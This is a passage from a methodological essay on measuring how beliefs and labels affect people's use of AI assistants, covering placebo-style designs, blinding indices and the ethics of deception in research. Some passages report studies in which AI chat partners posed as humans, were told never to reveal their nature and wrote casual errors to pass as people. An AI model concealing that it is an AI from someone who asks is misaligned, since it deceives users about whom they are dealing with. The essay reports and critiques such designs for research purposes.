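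The label also seemed to affect one measurement, not only people's ratings. In 22 people whose blood the team sampled for 14 hours, caffeine's half-life was 24 minutes longer when the label read "caffeine". Among all 83 people who got caffeine, the level after three hours was about 3 percent higher with that label. Hammami and colleagues conclude that belief may slow the body's processing of the drug. They had planned to test whether belief affects caffeine levels but hadn't expected this result, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

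The trial has two weaknesses that matter for AI studies. The team didn't check whether participants believed the labels, even though the consent form said the study was about the placebo effect. The investigator who handed over the capsules also knew what was in them and may have unintentionally given participants hints.

Simpler designs answer fewer questions. *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects* (Delleli, Diaz-Lara and Chtourou, 2026) compares the designs used to study caffeine and physical performance. An ordinary trial, in which nobody knows who got caffeine, can't measure the effect of belief. Giving everybody a placebo and varying only the description measures that effect but not the effect of caffeine. Enck and colleagues call this the "half" balanced placebo design, and the experiments with AdaptiMind and the computer mouse used it. Of the designs the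 paper compares, only the one with all four combinations can show whether belief and caffeine change each other's effects.

### Three effects from four averages

Write Y(received, told) for the average result of a group. The first number is 1 if people received the working system and 0 if they received the substitute. The second is 1 if they heard that they had the working system and 0 if they heard that they didn't. Y(1,0) is then the average for people who had the working system but thought they had the substitute. Three quantities follow:

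System effect = ½ × {[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]}

Belief effect = ½ × {[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]}

Interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The system effect compares people who were given the same description but received different things, averaged over the two descriptions. The belief effect compares people whose descriptions differed but who received the same thing. The interaction is the difference between the two square brackets in either formula, and it measures how much more the system adds for people who believe in it than for people who don't.

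Two invented cases show why the interaction matters. Graders score the work of people who use assistant A or assistant B, out of 100:

| Invented case | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | System effect | Belief effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 72 | 64 | 58 | 50 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 72 | 60 | 54 | 50 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

Assistant A adds 14 points both for believers (72 − 58) and for everyone else (64 − 50). Assistant B adds 18 points for believers (72 − 54) but only 10 for everyone else (60 − 50), which also averages 14. Belief adds 8 points whether people receive assistant A or its substitute. In the comparison for assistant B, belief adds 12 points for people who receive the assistant and 4 for people who receive the substitute.

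An ordinary comparison is between people who have the assistant and know it and people who don't have it and know that. In both cases, it gives 72 − 50 = 22 points. This difference is always the sum of the system effect and the belief effect, because Y(1,0) and Y(0,1) cancel when we add the two formulas, leaving Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). The ordinary comparison therefore can't show the interaction.

An office manager would want to know whether an assistant's benefit depends on what her staff think of AI. Assistant A adds 14 points whether they are keen or sceptical. Assistant B also adds 14 points on average, but 18 for keen staff and 10 for sceptical staff, perhaps because people who trust it ask it more questions and act on its good suggestions. With assistant B, it would therefore help to introduce it well. A placebo-controlled study would find that assistant B adds 18 points, but would not show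 that 8 of them depend on people's belief.

The interaction can also be negative, as it seemed to be with caffeine. That might happen with an assistant that makes occasional mistakes, if believers accept them and sceptics catch them. But a negative interaction can also come from the rating scale. If people already rate the system 6.5 out of 7 without any promotion, a flattering description can raise that rating by at most half a point, but it could raise the rating of a poor substitute by more. Detecting an interaction takes far more people than detecting either main effect.

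### Two models and two descriptions

A chatbot study can't copy the caffeine trial exactly, because people can tell whether they have a chatbot. Researchers can instead pair each of two working models with each of two descriptions. In the charity's study, half of the volunteers would get a strong model and half a weak one, through the same chat window. Within each half, volunteers would be randomly assigned to read either that the assistant is the newest version or that it is an old one.

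With the same formulas, the system effect is now the advantage of the strong model over the weak one, and the belief effect is the effect of expecting a new model rather than an old one. As with the word puzzles, only a further group given no description could show whether "new" raised people's hopes or "old" lowered them.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this design with 162 people. They used three GPT models from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each participant got one model, but first saw a page that introduced either that model or another from the same family. The page gave a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Participants then worked with the model they had been given to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn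 sets of letters into funny acronyms.

The page changed what people expected. Before starting, those who had read about a better model rated the intelligence of the model they were about to use 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a worse one. After the three tasks the gap was smaller but still present. GPT-5 graded the finished work against a fixed list of criteria. Quality was higher when the real model was better, and didn't detectably depend on the description. The study had nine people in each of the 18 combinations, so it could have missed a modest effect of belief on quality.

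Some of the other results are hard to interpret because Morabito and colleagues grouped participants by whether the page had oversold, undersold or correctly described the model. The design varies the description and the model separately, but this grouping mixes them. Only a weaker model can be oversold, so two thirds of the oversold participants had the weakest model in the family and none had the best. Among the undersold participants, two thirds had the best model and none had the weakest. In the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and handed in text closer to the model's own wording. The researchers present this as an effect of the description, and it may be, but people also send more messages when a weak model keeps giving them poor acronyms.

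This problem doesn't affect the ratings people gave beforehand, since nobody had used a model yet. It also doesn't explain the gap that remained afterwards, because people whose models had been oversold still thought better of them, although those models were worse on average. For behaviour, the analysis in the formulas is cleaner. It compares everyone who read one description with everyone who read another, averaged over the models they used.

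Morabito and colleagues also asked what made people change their minds about the model. Participants' views of whether the model had met expectations predicted the change, as did a rise in confidence, but the quality of their work didn't. The lack of a link with quality is the more informative result, because people who say the model exceeded expectations will naturally also say it was better than expected. A link between those two answers reveals little about why they changed their minds.

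### When an AI label lowers ratings

In the experiments with sham AI, telling people they would have an AI's help mostly raised their expectations. These experiments compared the sham AI with a plain mouse or with solving a puzzle without help. When the alternative is a person, the label "AI" tends to lower expectations, particularly for sympathy and advice.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described one of their own emotional experiences and received a reply that was always written by an AI. Those who thought a person had written it found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative feelings. The result held for long and short replies, different delays and different language models.

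Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that participants in the original study were told they were paired with an AI or with another participant, and then waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote. The wait made a human partner believable, since no person could have answered at once. The label changed empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with a newer model and analysed the answers of 272 people. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale.

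*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label made hardly any difference when the AI's reply concentrated on understanding the person's feelings, but made more difference when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. Some participants even preferred to wait for a person who would only read their story and not answer it. They wanted somebody to know what had happened to them, which no wording of an AI's reply can provide. Their lower ratings of AI replies may therefore accurately reflect what they missed, rather than prejudice about the text.

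Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that an AI had helped write it. They conclude that the suspicion lowered the ratings. However, they assigned the labels at random but not the suspicions, so the reverse could equally be true. Someone who finds a reply cold may start to wonder whether a machine wrote it. Zhao found a link in the same direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

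Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four short exchanges between a patient and an online health service, on subjects such as giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, but some were told they came from a human physician, some from an AI, and some from a physician working with an AI. The last description was true, because a physician had edited text from ChatGPT.

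In the first of Reis and colleagues' two experiments, people rated the "human" advice about 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than the "AI" advice, and more empathic by about the same amount, but no easier to understand. They rated advice attributed to an AI and a physician together no better than the "AI" advice. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved. But the only action they could take was to save a link to the service, and 19.3 percent of those with the "human" label did so, compared with 18.5 percent of those with the "AI" label, a difference that chance easily explains. Saving a link is a small commitment and may reflect curiosity, so it doesn't show that people would act on the advice.

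Neither team's results show whether AI gives good advice or sympathy. In the notation above, Rubin and colleagues measured Y(1,1) and Y(1,0), the ratings of AI replies under a true and a false label. They had no replies written by people, so they lacked Y(0,1) and Y(0,0) and couldn't calculate the system effect. If every reply had been twice as helpful, or useless, the experiment could have found the same difference between the labels. An experiment that varies only the label is a study of belief, as is one that gives everyone a sham.

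### Who wrote it and who people think wrote it

Several teams have also varied who wrote the text. For *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) collected 50 pieces of advice written by people and 50 by GPT-4, all for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. Each participant read five pieces, all with the same label. In the second of two experiments, which included 500 people in its analysis, every page repeated the label next to a symbol of a person or a robot.

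Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did the same with answers to medical questions from an online forum. Physicians had written some of the answers and ChatGPT the others, and 1,454 people each rated one answer as if they were the patient. In both studies the ratings ran from 1 to 5. Counting AI as 1 and a human as 0, the formulas give these results:

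| Rating | AI text, AI label | AI text, human label | Human text, AI label | Human text, human label | Effect of AI text | Effect of AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (Festor and colleagues) | 3.95 | 4.13 | 3.28 | 3.67 | +0.57 | −0.29 |
| Recognising the friend's feelings (Festor and colleagues) | 4.13 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 3.65 | +0.67 | −0.19 |
| Sharing the friend's feelings (Festor and colleagues) | 3.05 | 3.39 | 3.12 | 3.44 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
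| Empathy (Ruben and colleagues) | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 | +1.02 | −0.30 |

The AI's text raised quality ratings, while the AI label lowered them. Comparing only the correctly labelled texts would put the AI ahead by 3.95 − 3.67 = 0.28 points, about half the effect of its text. Festor and colleagues put the label's effect on quality at 0.26 standard deviations. The AI's largest advantage, 0.68 standard deviations, was in recognising the friend's feelings (cognitive empathy). The label's effect on that rating didn't pass the team's strict test. Only the label had a detectable effect on ratings for sharing the friend's feelings. None of the interactions in the table was statistically significant.

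The two effects can also cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment on whether people feel heard. AI replies did better than human ones overall, but an AI label lowered the ratings, so correctly labelled AI and human replies were rated equally. Researchers using only correct labels would have concluded that it makes no difference who replies, and missed two opposite effects of about the same size.

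The effect of the text in these studies may not hold for other texts. Festor and colleagues picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 had written its share under instructions to sound human. The physicians in the other study were answering strangers on a forum, unpaid and perhaps in a hurry, and would probably write differently to their own patients. The effect of the label is easier to generalise. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, also finds that people rate a text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it.

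But a label affects ratings only if people notice it. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, which used three reminders instead of symbols on every page, the label had no clear effect on any rating. People in that experiment who were told nothing about the author rated the quality of the AI's advice at 4.08, compared with 4.13 for people given the human label and 3.91 for people given the AI label. The AI label may therefore lower ratings more than the human label raises them, but the advice was chosen for its human tone, so people given no label may have assumed that a person wrote it.

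### Reading a reply and working together

In most label experiments, people read a finished text. The label can only change what they think of the text, so their beliefs can't affect the quality of the result. In joint work, people who trust the assistant may hand over more of the task and end up with a different result.

Joint work also gives people more than the label to judge by. Someone who reads one paragraph of medical advice and can't judge its accuracy must rely mostly on the author's name. After an hour with an assistant, she knows whether it understood her questions. The label should matter less by then, and some evidence suggests it does. *Third-party evaluators* also mentions a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited in several ways, whether they believed they were talking to a person or to an AI.

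In the meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), studies in which people interacted with their partner in real time showed no significant difference between human and artificial partners on qualities such as rapport and empathy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those studies also differ from the rest in other ways, and "no significant difference" may only mean that the estimate was imprecise. The researchers also found that people liked artificial partners less than human ones when the two looked different, but not detectably less when they looked the same. This is another reason to put human and AI helpers behind the same chat window.

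Experience doesn't always correct a false impression. People who had read a flattering page about a weak model still had a false impression after using it, though their three tasks were short, with a minimum of five minutes each. An effect measured on single replies may be too large for joint work if people learn what the assistant can do, or too small if their belief changes how they use it. Researchers interested in joint work therefore have to study it directly.

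### When people don't believe the description

The formulas assume that people believe what they are told. Enck and colleagues warn that sceptical participants, particularly medical students, may wonder why researchers are announcing what is in the capsule, and suggest a cover story to explain it. Chatbot studies have less need for a cover story because products normally come with a name and a description. But a chatbot is much easier to check than a capsule, since users can ask the model its name or ask a supposedly old model about a recent event. Users who think a person is typing will also be suspicious if 300 faultless words arrive in four seconds.

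Disbelief blurs the results and also makes the system look better than it is. Suppose that, in the example of the invented assistant A, half of the people given a false description disbelieve it and perform like people who were told the truth. Y(1,0) rises from 64 to 68, halfway to 72, and Y(0,1) falls from 58 to 54, halfway to 50. The formulas now give a system effect of 18 points instead of 14 and a belief effect of 4 instead of 8. The total is still 22, but half of the belief effect is now wrongly counted as part of the system effect.

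The results are distorted differently if only the people with the substitute see through the description, which is likely when its poor replies reveal what it is. The averages are then 72, 64, 54 and 50. The formulas give a system effect of 16, a belief effect of 6 and an interaction of 4, although the true interaction is zero.

Most researchers check only whether participants remember the description. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments in comments, 82 to 88 percent of participants could name the source under four of the labels. Some confused two labels that both described joint work by a person and an AI. Morabito and colleagues let people continue only if they passed three questions about the model's page. But a participant can remember that the page said "GPT-5" without believing it. It is better to ask people what they think they are using,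 once after they read the description and again at the end. The second answer has to be interpreted with care, because someone who had a good session may conclude from it that the model was new.

Excluding everyone who fails such a check can undo the random assignment, so it is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, as with participants who secretly use AI. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept those who named the stated author correctly, summarised the patient's question accurately and passed an attention check. That left 978 people with the physician label but only 476 with the chatbot label. If about equal numbers started with each label, the exclusions removed roughly a fifth of the physician group and more than three fifths of the chatbot group, and those who remained may no longer be comparable. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 people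 couldn't recall their instructions. After all exclusions, 268 people remained with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label.

Enck and colleagues also propose a design that avoids announcing what each person has. In a chatbot version, researchers would tell everybody that they will use both the new model and the old one, on two different days and in random order. Some people would do so, but others would get the new model twice or the old one twice. If people who had the same model on both days rate its help much higher on one day, the model can't be the reason. The reason may be their guess about which model they had each day, but it may also be practice, mood or an easier task. Half of the participants are still told something false, but nobody has to believe that a strong model is an old one while using it. In 2011, Enck and colleagues knew of no study that had used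 this design.

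## Blinding the people involved and checking that it held

Varying how the AI is described to volunteers only works if they learn nothing that contradicts the description. A volunteer who has read that she has the newest model may stop believing it if a research assistant looks apologetic or the chatbot prints its real name. Researchers may want to hide from volunteers that an AI is involved, which model it is, and what the study is meant to find out.

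Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that it is usually impossible to hide from participants whether they are working with an AI. One exception is a text chat among strangers, where an AI can pass as a human member of the group. Blinding the people who score or analyse the work helps only in part, because the participants' expectations have already affected the work.

If everyone has a chatbot in the same window, a volunteer can know that she is using AI without knowing whether it is the strong model or the weak one. The hypothesis is often the easiest thing to hide, even from someone who knows which model she has. The charity could truthfully describe its study as research on how volunteers write grant applications. Volunteers who get an assistant will guess that it matters to the study, but they needn't know whether the researchers expect it to help, or whether the researchers care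 about their scores, speed or confidence.

### Who could find out, and what it would change

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting separately whether participants, staff, outcome assessors and analysts knew which condition each participant was in, and stating where blinding was impossible. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves studies, but separate reporting is sensible because people in each role can bias the result in different ways.

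Like people who know they have no AI, participants who discover that they have the weaker model may lose heart, which exaggerates the strong model's advantage, or try harder, which hides it. Researchers should therefore keep participants from discussing their chatbots with each other, because two volunteers who share an office can quickly find out that theirs behave differently.

Staff can affect the result even before participants are assigned to groups. A coordinator who knows that the next place is in the AI group may save it for someone keen. *Allocation concealment* means that nobody who enrols participants can foresee or influence the next assignment. The simplest method is to have a computer assign each volunteer after they have joined. The guidelines also recommend recording which software made the assignments, who ran it and the random seed, a number that lets others regenerate the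 same sequence of assignments.

After the assignment, a staff member who knows which condition each volunteer is in may introduce the AI with extra enthusiasm, or give a hint out of pity to a struggling volunteer in the other group. In the caffeine trial, the investigator who handed over the capsules knew what was in them. A chatbot study can avoid this more easily than a drug trial. Each volunteer's login can open the assigned model, everyone can read the same written instructions, and a technician with no other part in the study can deal with faults.

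Outcome assessors may recognise which condition a piece of work came from because of a file name or a leftover chatbot phrase, and then mark it according to what they think of AI. Someone else should remove such traces before the assessors see the work.

Analysts make many small decisions, such as whether to drop a volunteer who pasted in an old application or stopped halfway. If they know which group is which, they may drop more of these volunteers from one group without noticing. A colleague can replace the group names with random letters and keep the key until the analysis is final. If one group had no AI, analysts could still identify it by its missing chat logs, so they should get only the scores at first, and the logs once the main result is settled.

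### When the participants are also the authors

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had the same people fill several of these roles. They studied computational reproduction, which means rerunning a published paper's code to see whether it gives the published result. AI agents had scored almost perfectly on CORE-Bench, a standard test of this skill, so the team wanted to know how much an agent helps a person do the same kind of work.

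Five of the authors served as participants, working on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without any generative AI, for a total of 50 sessions. Participants were randomly assigned their papers and whether to use the agent for each one.

The same five had also selected the papers, so nobody worked on a paper they had come across during the selection. For the social science papers, the person who selected a paper knew whether earlier researchers had fully reproduced its results, but the person who attempted it did not. Someone who knew a paper had a fault might have given up on it early. But the team couldn't hide the agent from the person using it, and the participants all knew what the study was about because they were its authors.

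Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did, so the true ratio is probably higher. People who hope the agent will do well may work more slowly alone, but they would have to slow down a great deal to double the time. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did the whole job after a person started it, so the person's enthusiasm could hardly have made it faster. The agent therefore plausibly saves a lot of time, though the exact amount is less certain.

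Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge the risk of demand effects and publish detailed session logs. Outsiders can search these for long pauses, though the logs don't show why someone paused. The participants' opinions are weaker evidence, because the participants were themselves authors on the paper and answered a questionnaire about where the agent had "added value", which presupposes that it had. Recruiting five outsiders with similar training, and not telling them the hypothesis, would have removed much of this problem for little extra money or effort.

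### How people recognise a model

Even if the interfaces and descriptions are identical, people can recognise a model by its speed, style and errors, and by what it writes about itself. Researchers should make these features the same across models, except for any they are studying.

The software can match the models' speeds by delaying the faster model's replies. A fixed wait would look odd before a one-word answer, so it is better to copy the slower model's usual delay for a reply of that length. But if an organisation is deciding which model to buy, the difference in speed should stay, because speed is part of what it is buying.

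To keep style from revealing which model wrote a reply, researchers can give both models the same instructions about length, headings and emojis, and have the software strip out any remaining formatting. A third model could hide more of the differences by rewriting every reply in one style. However, it might also correct the weak model's mistakes, and then the study would no longer compare the two models.

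Researchers have to leave substantive errors in the replies. If the strong model is better because it adds up a budget correctly, putting mistakes into its replies would remove the quality being tested. Some people will therefore recognise the weak model by its mistakes, and researchers can at most find out how many do.

If a user asks a chatbot its name, both models can truthfully answer that they can't say during the study, and a filter can catch product names. If both models can search the web, they are harder to tell apart by asking about recent events. Each model should also stay the same throughout the study, because participants might notice a change. One of the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update.

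Researchers can test the matching before the trial. They show other people pairs of replies to requests that both models handle equally well, such as rescheduling a meeting, and ask which reply came from the newer model. If people are right much more than half the time, some cue unrelated to quality remains.

### AI teammates that nobody announced

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) hid even the presence of AI. They analysed data from 905 people who each did a task alone, discussed it for ten minutes in a three-member text chat, and then did it again alone. The task was to rank items for survival after a crash in the snow, decide what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma, or invent a film plot. The researchers didn't tell participants that some teammates might be AI.

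Of the participants, 278 were in all-human groups, 361 were in groups of two people and one AI, and 266 were alone with two AIs. The researchers instructed each AI to be either supportive or contrarian. Groups with two AIs had two supportive ones, two contrarian ones, or one of each.

To help disguise the AIs, the team controlled the timing and style of their messages. About every 25 seconds, the program checked the chat and had a 50 percent chance of posting, for an average of one message every 50 seconds. It never posted more than three messages in a row, and if two AIs tried to post at once, one waited ten seconds. The AIs wrote casually, with occasional small errors, and had instructions never to reveal what they were. The errors did no harm because the experiment was about manner, not accuracy. The AIs' messages were still clearly longer than people's.

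At the end, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure. They recognised 30.8 percent of the AIs, but also mistook 27.6 percent of the humans for AI. They correctly identified 55.8 percent of the humans, and were unsure in 16.7 percent of all judgements. Recognition didn't detectably depend on the task or the group's composition, though the strict correction for 47 tests could have hidden a modest difference. People who had expected AI from the start, or had chatted for an hour, might have done better.

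The AIs' manner still had an effect. With one contrarian AI, people felt 0.67 standard deviations less safe speaking up than in all-human groups, and blinded raters scored the discussion 0.86 lower. One supportive AI raised the discussion score by 0.59. Adjusting for how well people recognised the AIs did not change these main results, so beliefs about AI probably don't explain them. In the survival task, people who had talked with another person and a contrarian AI improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups. The contrarian AI may therefore have been a more useful teammate in at least this one of the three tasks, despite being less pleasant.

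### Expectations before the task

Before a volunteer uses the assistant, the charity could ask her what score out of 100 she expects for an application written with it and for one written without it. The difference is the gain she expects.

It helps to ask volunteers how much they expect to gain before assignment and again after they have read the description, since the change shows how the description affected their expectations. Suppose everyone reads the same neutral text. If the strong model's group then expects to gain 12 points and the weak model's group 11, the two groups start with similar beliefs. If they expect 12 and 5, but expected about the same before assignment, something has probably revealed which model each group has, perhaps a staff member's remark.

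Asking participants what they expect may affect them, since a volunteer who has predicted a large gain may work harder to achieve it or guess what the study is about. To check, researchers can ask only a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' results. They should also ask staff what they expect, because staff can pass on their hopes without meaning to.

### Guesses about the condition

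Later, researchers can ask people which system they think they had. For each group separately, the *blinding index* is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone in the group,

where "everyone" includes people who answered "don't know". An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, −1 that everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 that there were as many right guesses as wrong ones. Suppose the charity gives 100 volunteers the real assistant and 100 a sham:

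| Group | Guessed "real" | Guessed "sham" | Unsure | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real assistant | 60 | 25 | 15 | (60 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.35 |
| Sham | 55 | 25 | 20 | (25 − 55) ÷ 100 = −0.30 |

Heejung Bang and her colleagues introduced this index in 2004. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (2025), Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang give 0.2 or 0.3 as the usual limits for acceptable blinding, but call them ad hoc. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, classes any group at or above 0.2 as "unblinded". The group with the real assistant would count as unblinded by that rule, but that means only that more people guessed right than wrong.

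In the charity's case, most people in both groups thought they had the real assistant, so most of the sham group guessed wrong. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, calls this pattern "wishful thinking". It also occurred in an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture and 19 of the 21 who had the sham guessed that their treatment was real, which gave indices of 1 for the real group and −0.81 for the sham group.

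Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, argue that blinding has worked if both groups believe the same thing, whatever that is. They would replace the two indices with the difference between the groups in the share who guessed "real", leaving out the unsure. That share was 71 percent with the real assistant and 69 percent with the sham, a difference of 0.02. Adding the two original indices gives a similar answer, 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. If both groups had an index of 0.35 instead, the sum would be 0.70. Then 60 people with the real assistant but only 25 with the sham might think they had the real one, and belief could account for part of the difference in their scores.

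Both groups' indices are worth reporting, along with the comparison between them. The comparison shows whether people found out which assistant they had. The separate indices show what each group believed, and so whom the result applies to. Here it applies mostly to people who thought the assistant was real.

Yan and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. The index for guesses about teammates is about −0.22 for AI teammates and 0.28 for human ones, because people tended to assume a teammate was human.

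The index also works for assessors. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate it for a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings made by either an AI or sonographers, the specialists who take ultrasound scans. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, so the cardiologists could barely tell the AI's readings from the sonographers'. They saw only the readings and didn't talk to the AI.

"Don't know" answers are hard to interpret. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues describe, 8 of 28 patients gave this answer at one hospital and 52 of 72 at another, probably because staff put the question differently. Many such answers can also hide a failure of blinding. If 15 people in each group guess right and the other 85 are unsure, the index is only 0.15, although nobody guessed wrong. Petroff and colleagues would therefore make everyone guess, but people with no idea may then skip the question.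 A reasonable compromise, used in a trial of cholesterol drugs, is to allow "don't know" and then ask those people for their best guess.

### When a right guess means that the system works

The better a system works, the more of its users will guess correctly at the end whether they had the real assistant, even if nothing went wrong with the blinding. For example, a volunteer may guess that she had the real assistant because it found a mistake in her budget.

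Petroff and colleagues recommend asking participants to guess their group soon after assignment, before they can feel the treatment working, but late enough to detect a leak of information. This is difficult with a chatbot, because its first good answer may both reveal the model and help the user. Researchers can ask once after a short, trivial warm-up chat and again at the end. If the groups' guesses differ after the warm-up, the cause is probably speed or style. If they differ only at the end, the cause may be the quality of the help.

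Asking people the reason for their guess also helps. The patients in the heart trial had to say whether their guess rested on a specific piece of information or was just an assumption. Some counted guesses as information, so it is better to have people write the reason in their own words. "It told me its name" and "it answered instantly" suggest a leak, while "it found the mistake in my budget" suggests real help. Someone who doesn't know which condition each person was in should sort the answers.

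Leaving out everyone who correctly guessed which assistant they had can make a helpful assistant look useless. Suppose half of the volunteers with the real assistant get helpful advice, score 76 and guess "real", while the other half score 64 and guess "sham". If the volunteers with the sham average 64 whatever they guess, the real assistant adds 6 points, because its group averages 70. Without the correct guessers, both groups average 64, so the real assistant appears to add nothing.

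### Deception, consent and debriefing

Not telling a volunteer which of two models she has is different from telling her that an old model is new. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, make this distinction for medicine. In an ordinary drug trial, people agree not to know whether they get the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells them anything false. In a told/received design, researchers lie to half the participants. Miller and colleagues reject the defense that this is like telling everyday white lies, because people usually tell those to benefit the person they deceive, whereas researchers deceive participants to benefit science.

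Withholding information can also turn into lying during a conversation. Yan and colleagues instructed their AIs never to reveal what they were, so a participant who asked directly could not have got an honest answer.

The American Psychological Association's 2002 rules allow deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also let participants withdraw their data and explain the deception to them, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends.

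This explanation, the *debriefing*, should say what was false, why, and which system the person really used. Otherwise, someone who was told that a weak model was the newest one may keep trusting it. If participants know each other, researchers may need to wait until everyone has finished, so that the secret doesn't spread. People should be able to withdraw easily and still be paid. Researchers should report how many withdrew from each group, because the groups may no longer be alike if the people who felt most deceived all leave the same one. Yan and colleagues told everyone about the AI teammates at the end and received no complaints.

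Miller and colleagues don't think debriefing is enough, because it comes too late for people to refuse. They propose *authorised deception*, in which the researchers state on the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed part of the study, that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks accurately, and that they will explain the deception afterwards. People can then agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception is.

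A warning about deception might make people suspicious, though Miller and colleagues cite two experiments that found no sign of this. In one, students expected electric shocks that never came, and those who had read that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the rest. In the other, 68 students judged who was responsible in a rape case, and a warning that they might be "purposefully misinformed" made no detectable difference. This evidence is weak because psychology students may expect deception anyway. A warning might also matter more with a chatbot, because a suspicious user can question it.

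For *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* (2007), Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues asked doctors and people who had experienced depression about several forms of deception. Authorised deception was the most widely accepted, though some respondents thought participants would guess what was false. The researchers concluded that the safeguards needed to make such a trial ethical would probably also weaken it, and that it was unlikely to be feasible for antidepressants. A study of writing assistants puts people at much less risk, so the case against using deception is weaker.

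Dowrick and colleagues also discussed a description that is literally true. Researchers tell people that they will "probably" get a placebo, and two thirds of them do. Applied to two AI models, the options compare as follows:

| What participants hear | Is it false? | What the study can measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will use one of two AI models. We will tell you which at the end." | No | What the better model adds when nobody knows which one they have | It can't measure the effect of belief |
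| "You will probably get the new model", or "probably the old one", which is true for two thirds | No | The effects of the model and of belief | Beliefs differ less between the groups |
| "You have the new model", or "the old one", which is false for half, after a general warning | Yes | The effects of the model and of belief | The warning may make people suspicious |
| The same, with no warning | Yes | The effects of the model and of belief | People can't choose whether to take part in deceptive research |

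Telling people which model they "probably" have, instead of stating it firmly, means the study needs many more participants. Suppose the effect of belief is proportional to how likely people think it is that they have the new model. If one group puts the chance at two thirds and the other at one third, the study will pick up only a third of the effect that firm statements would produce. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people.

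A charity that only wants to know which model is better can use the neutral description in the first row. Because this honest method answers its question, deceiving anyone would be unjustified under the psychologists' rules.

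## Ratings by people who did not take part

A *third-party rater* judges the work or the transcript without having taken part in the interaction. The people who grade the charity's applications are one example, and researchers can blind them without deceiving anyone. But a friendly transcript or polished prose can still sway such raters, and what their scores mean depends on what the researchers show them.

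### The application or the conversation

The charity first has to decide whether raters will see the finished application, the transcript of the volunteer's conversation with the assistant, or both.

Raters who see only the application judge what a foundation would judge, and they don't see the assistant's compliments to the volunteer. But they can't tell who contributed what. A score of 75 could belong to a gifted volunteer who ignored the assistant or to a weak writer who pasted in its first answer. The score is evidence of help only when compared with other scores, preferably those of volunteers randomly assigned to work without the assistant. Without such a group, volunteers can write a draft unaided and then revise it with the assistant. Raters then score both drafts without being told which came first, as was done with the language model that graded Naveed and Fain's emails. People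 also improve their drafts just by rereading them, so the gain may overstate the assistant's help.

Raters can see from the transcript whether the assistant or the volunteer noticed that the budget didn't add up, and whether the volunteer turned down bad advice. But they also read every friendly remark that may have made the volunteer like the assistant, and those remarks may influence their ratings too.

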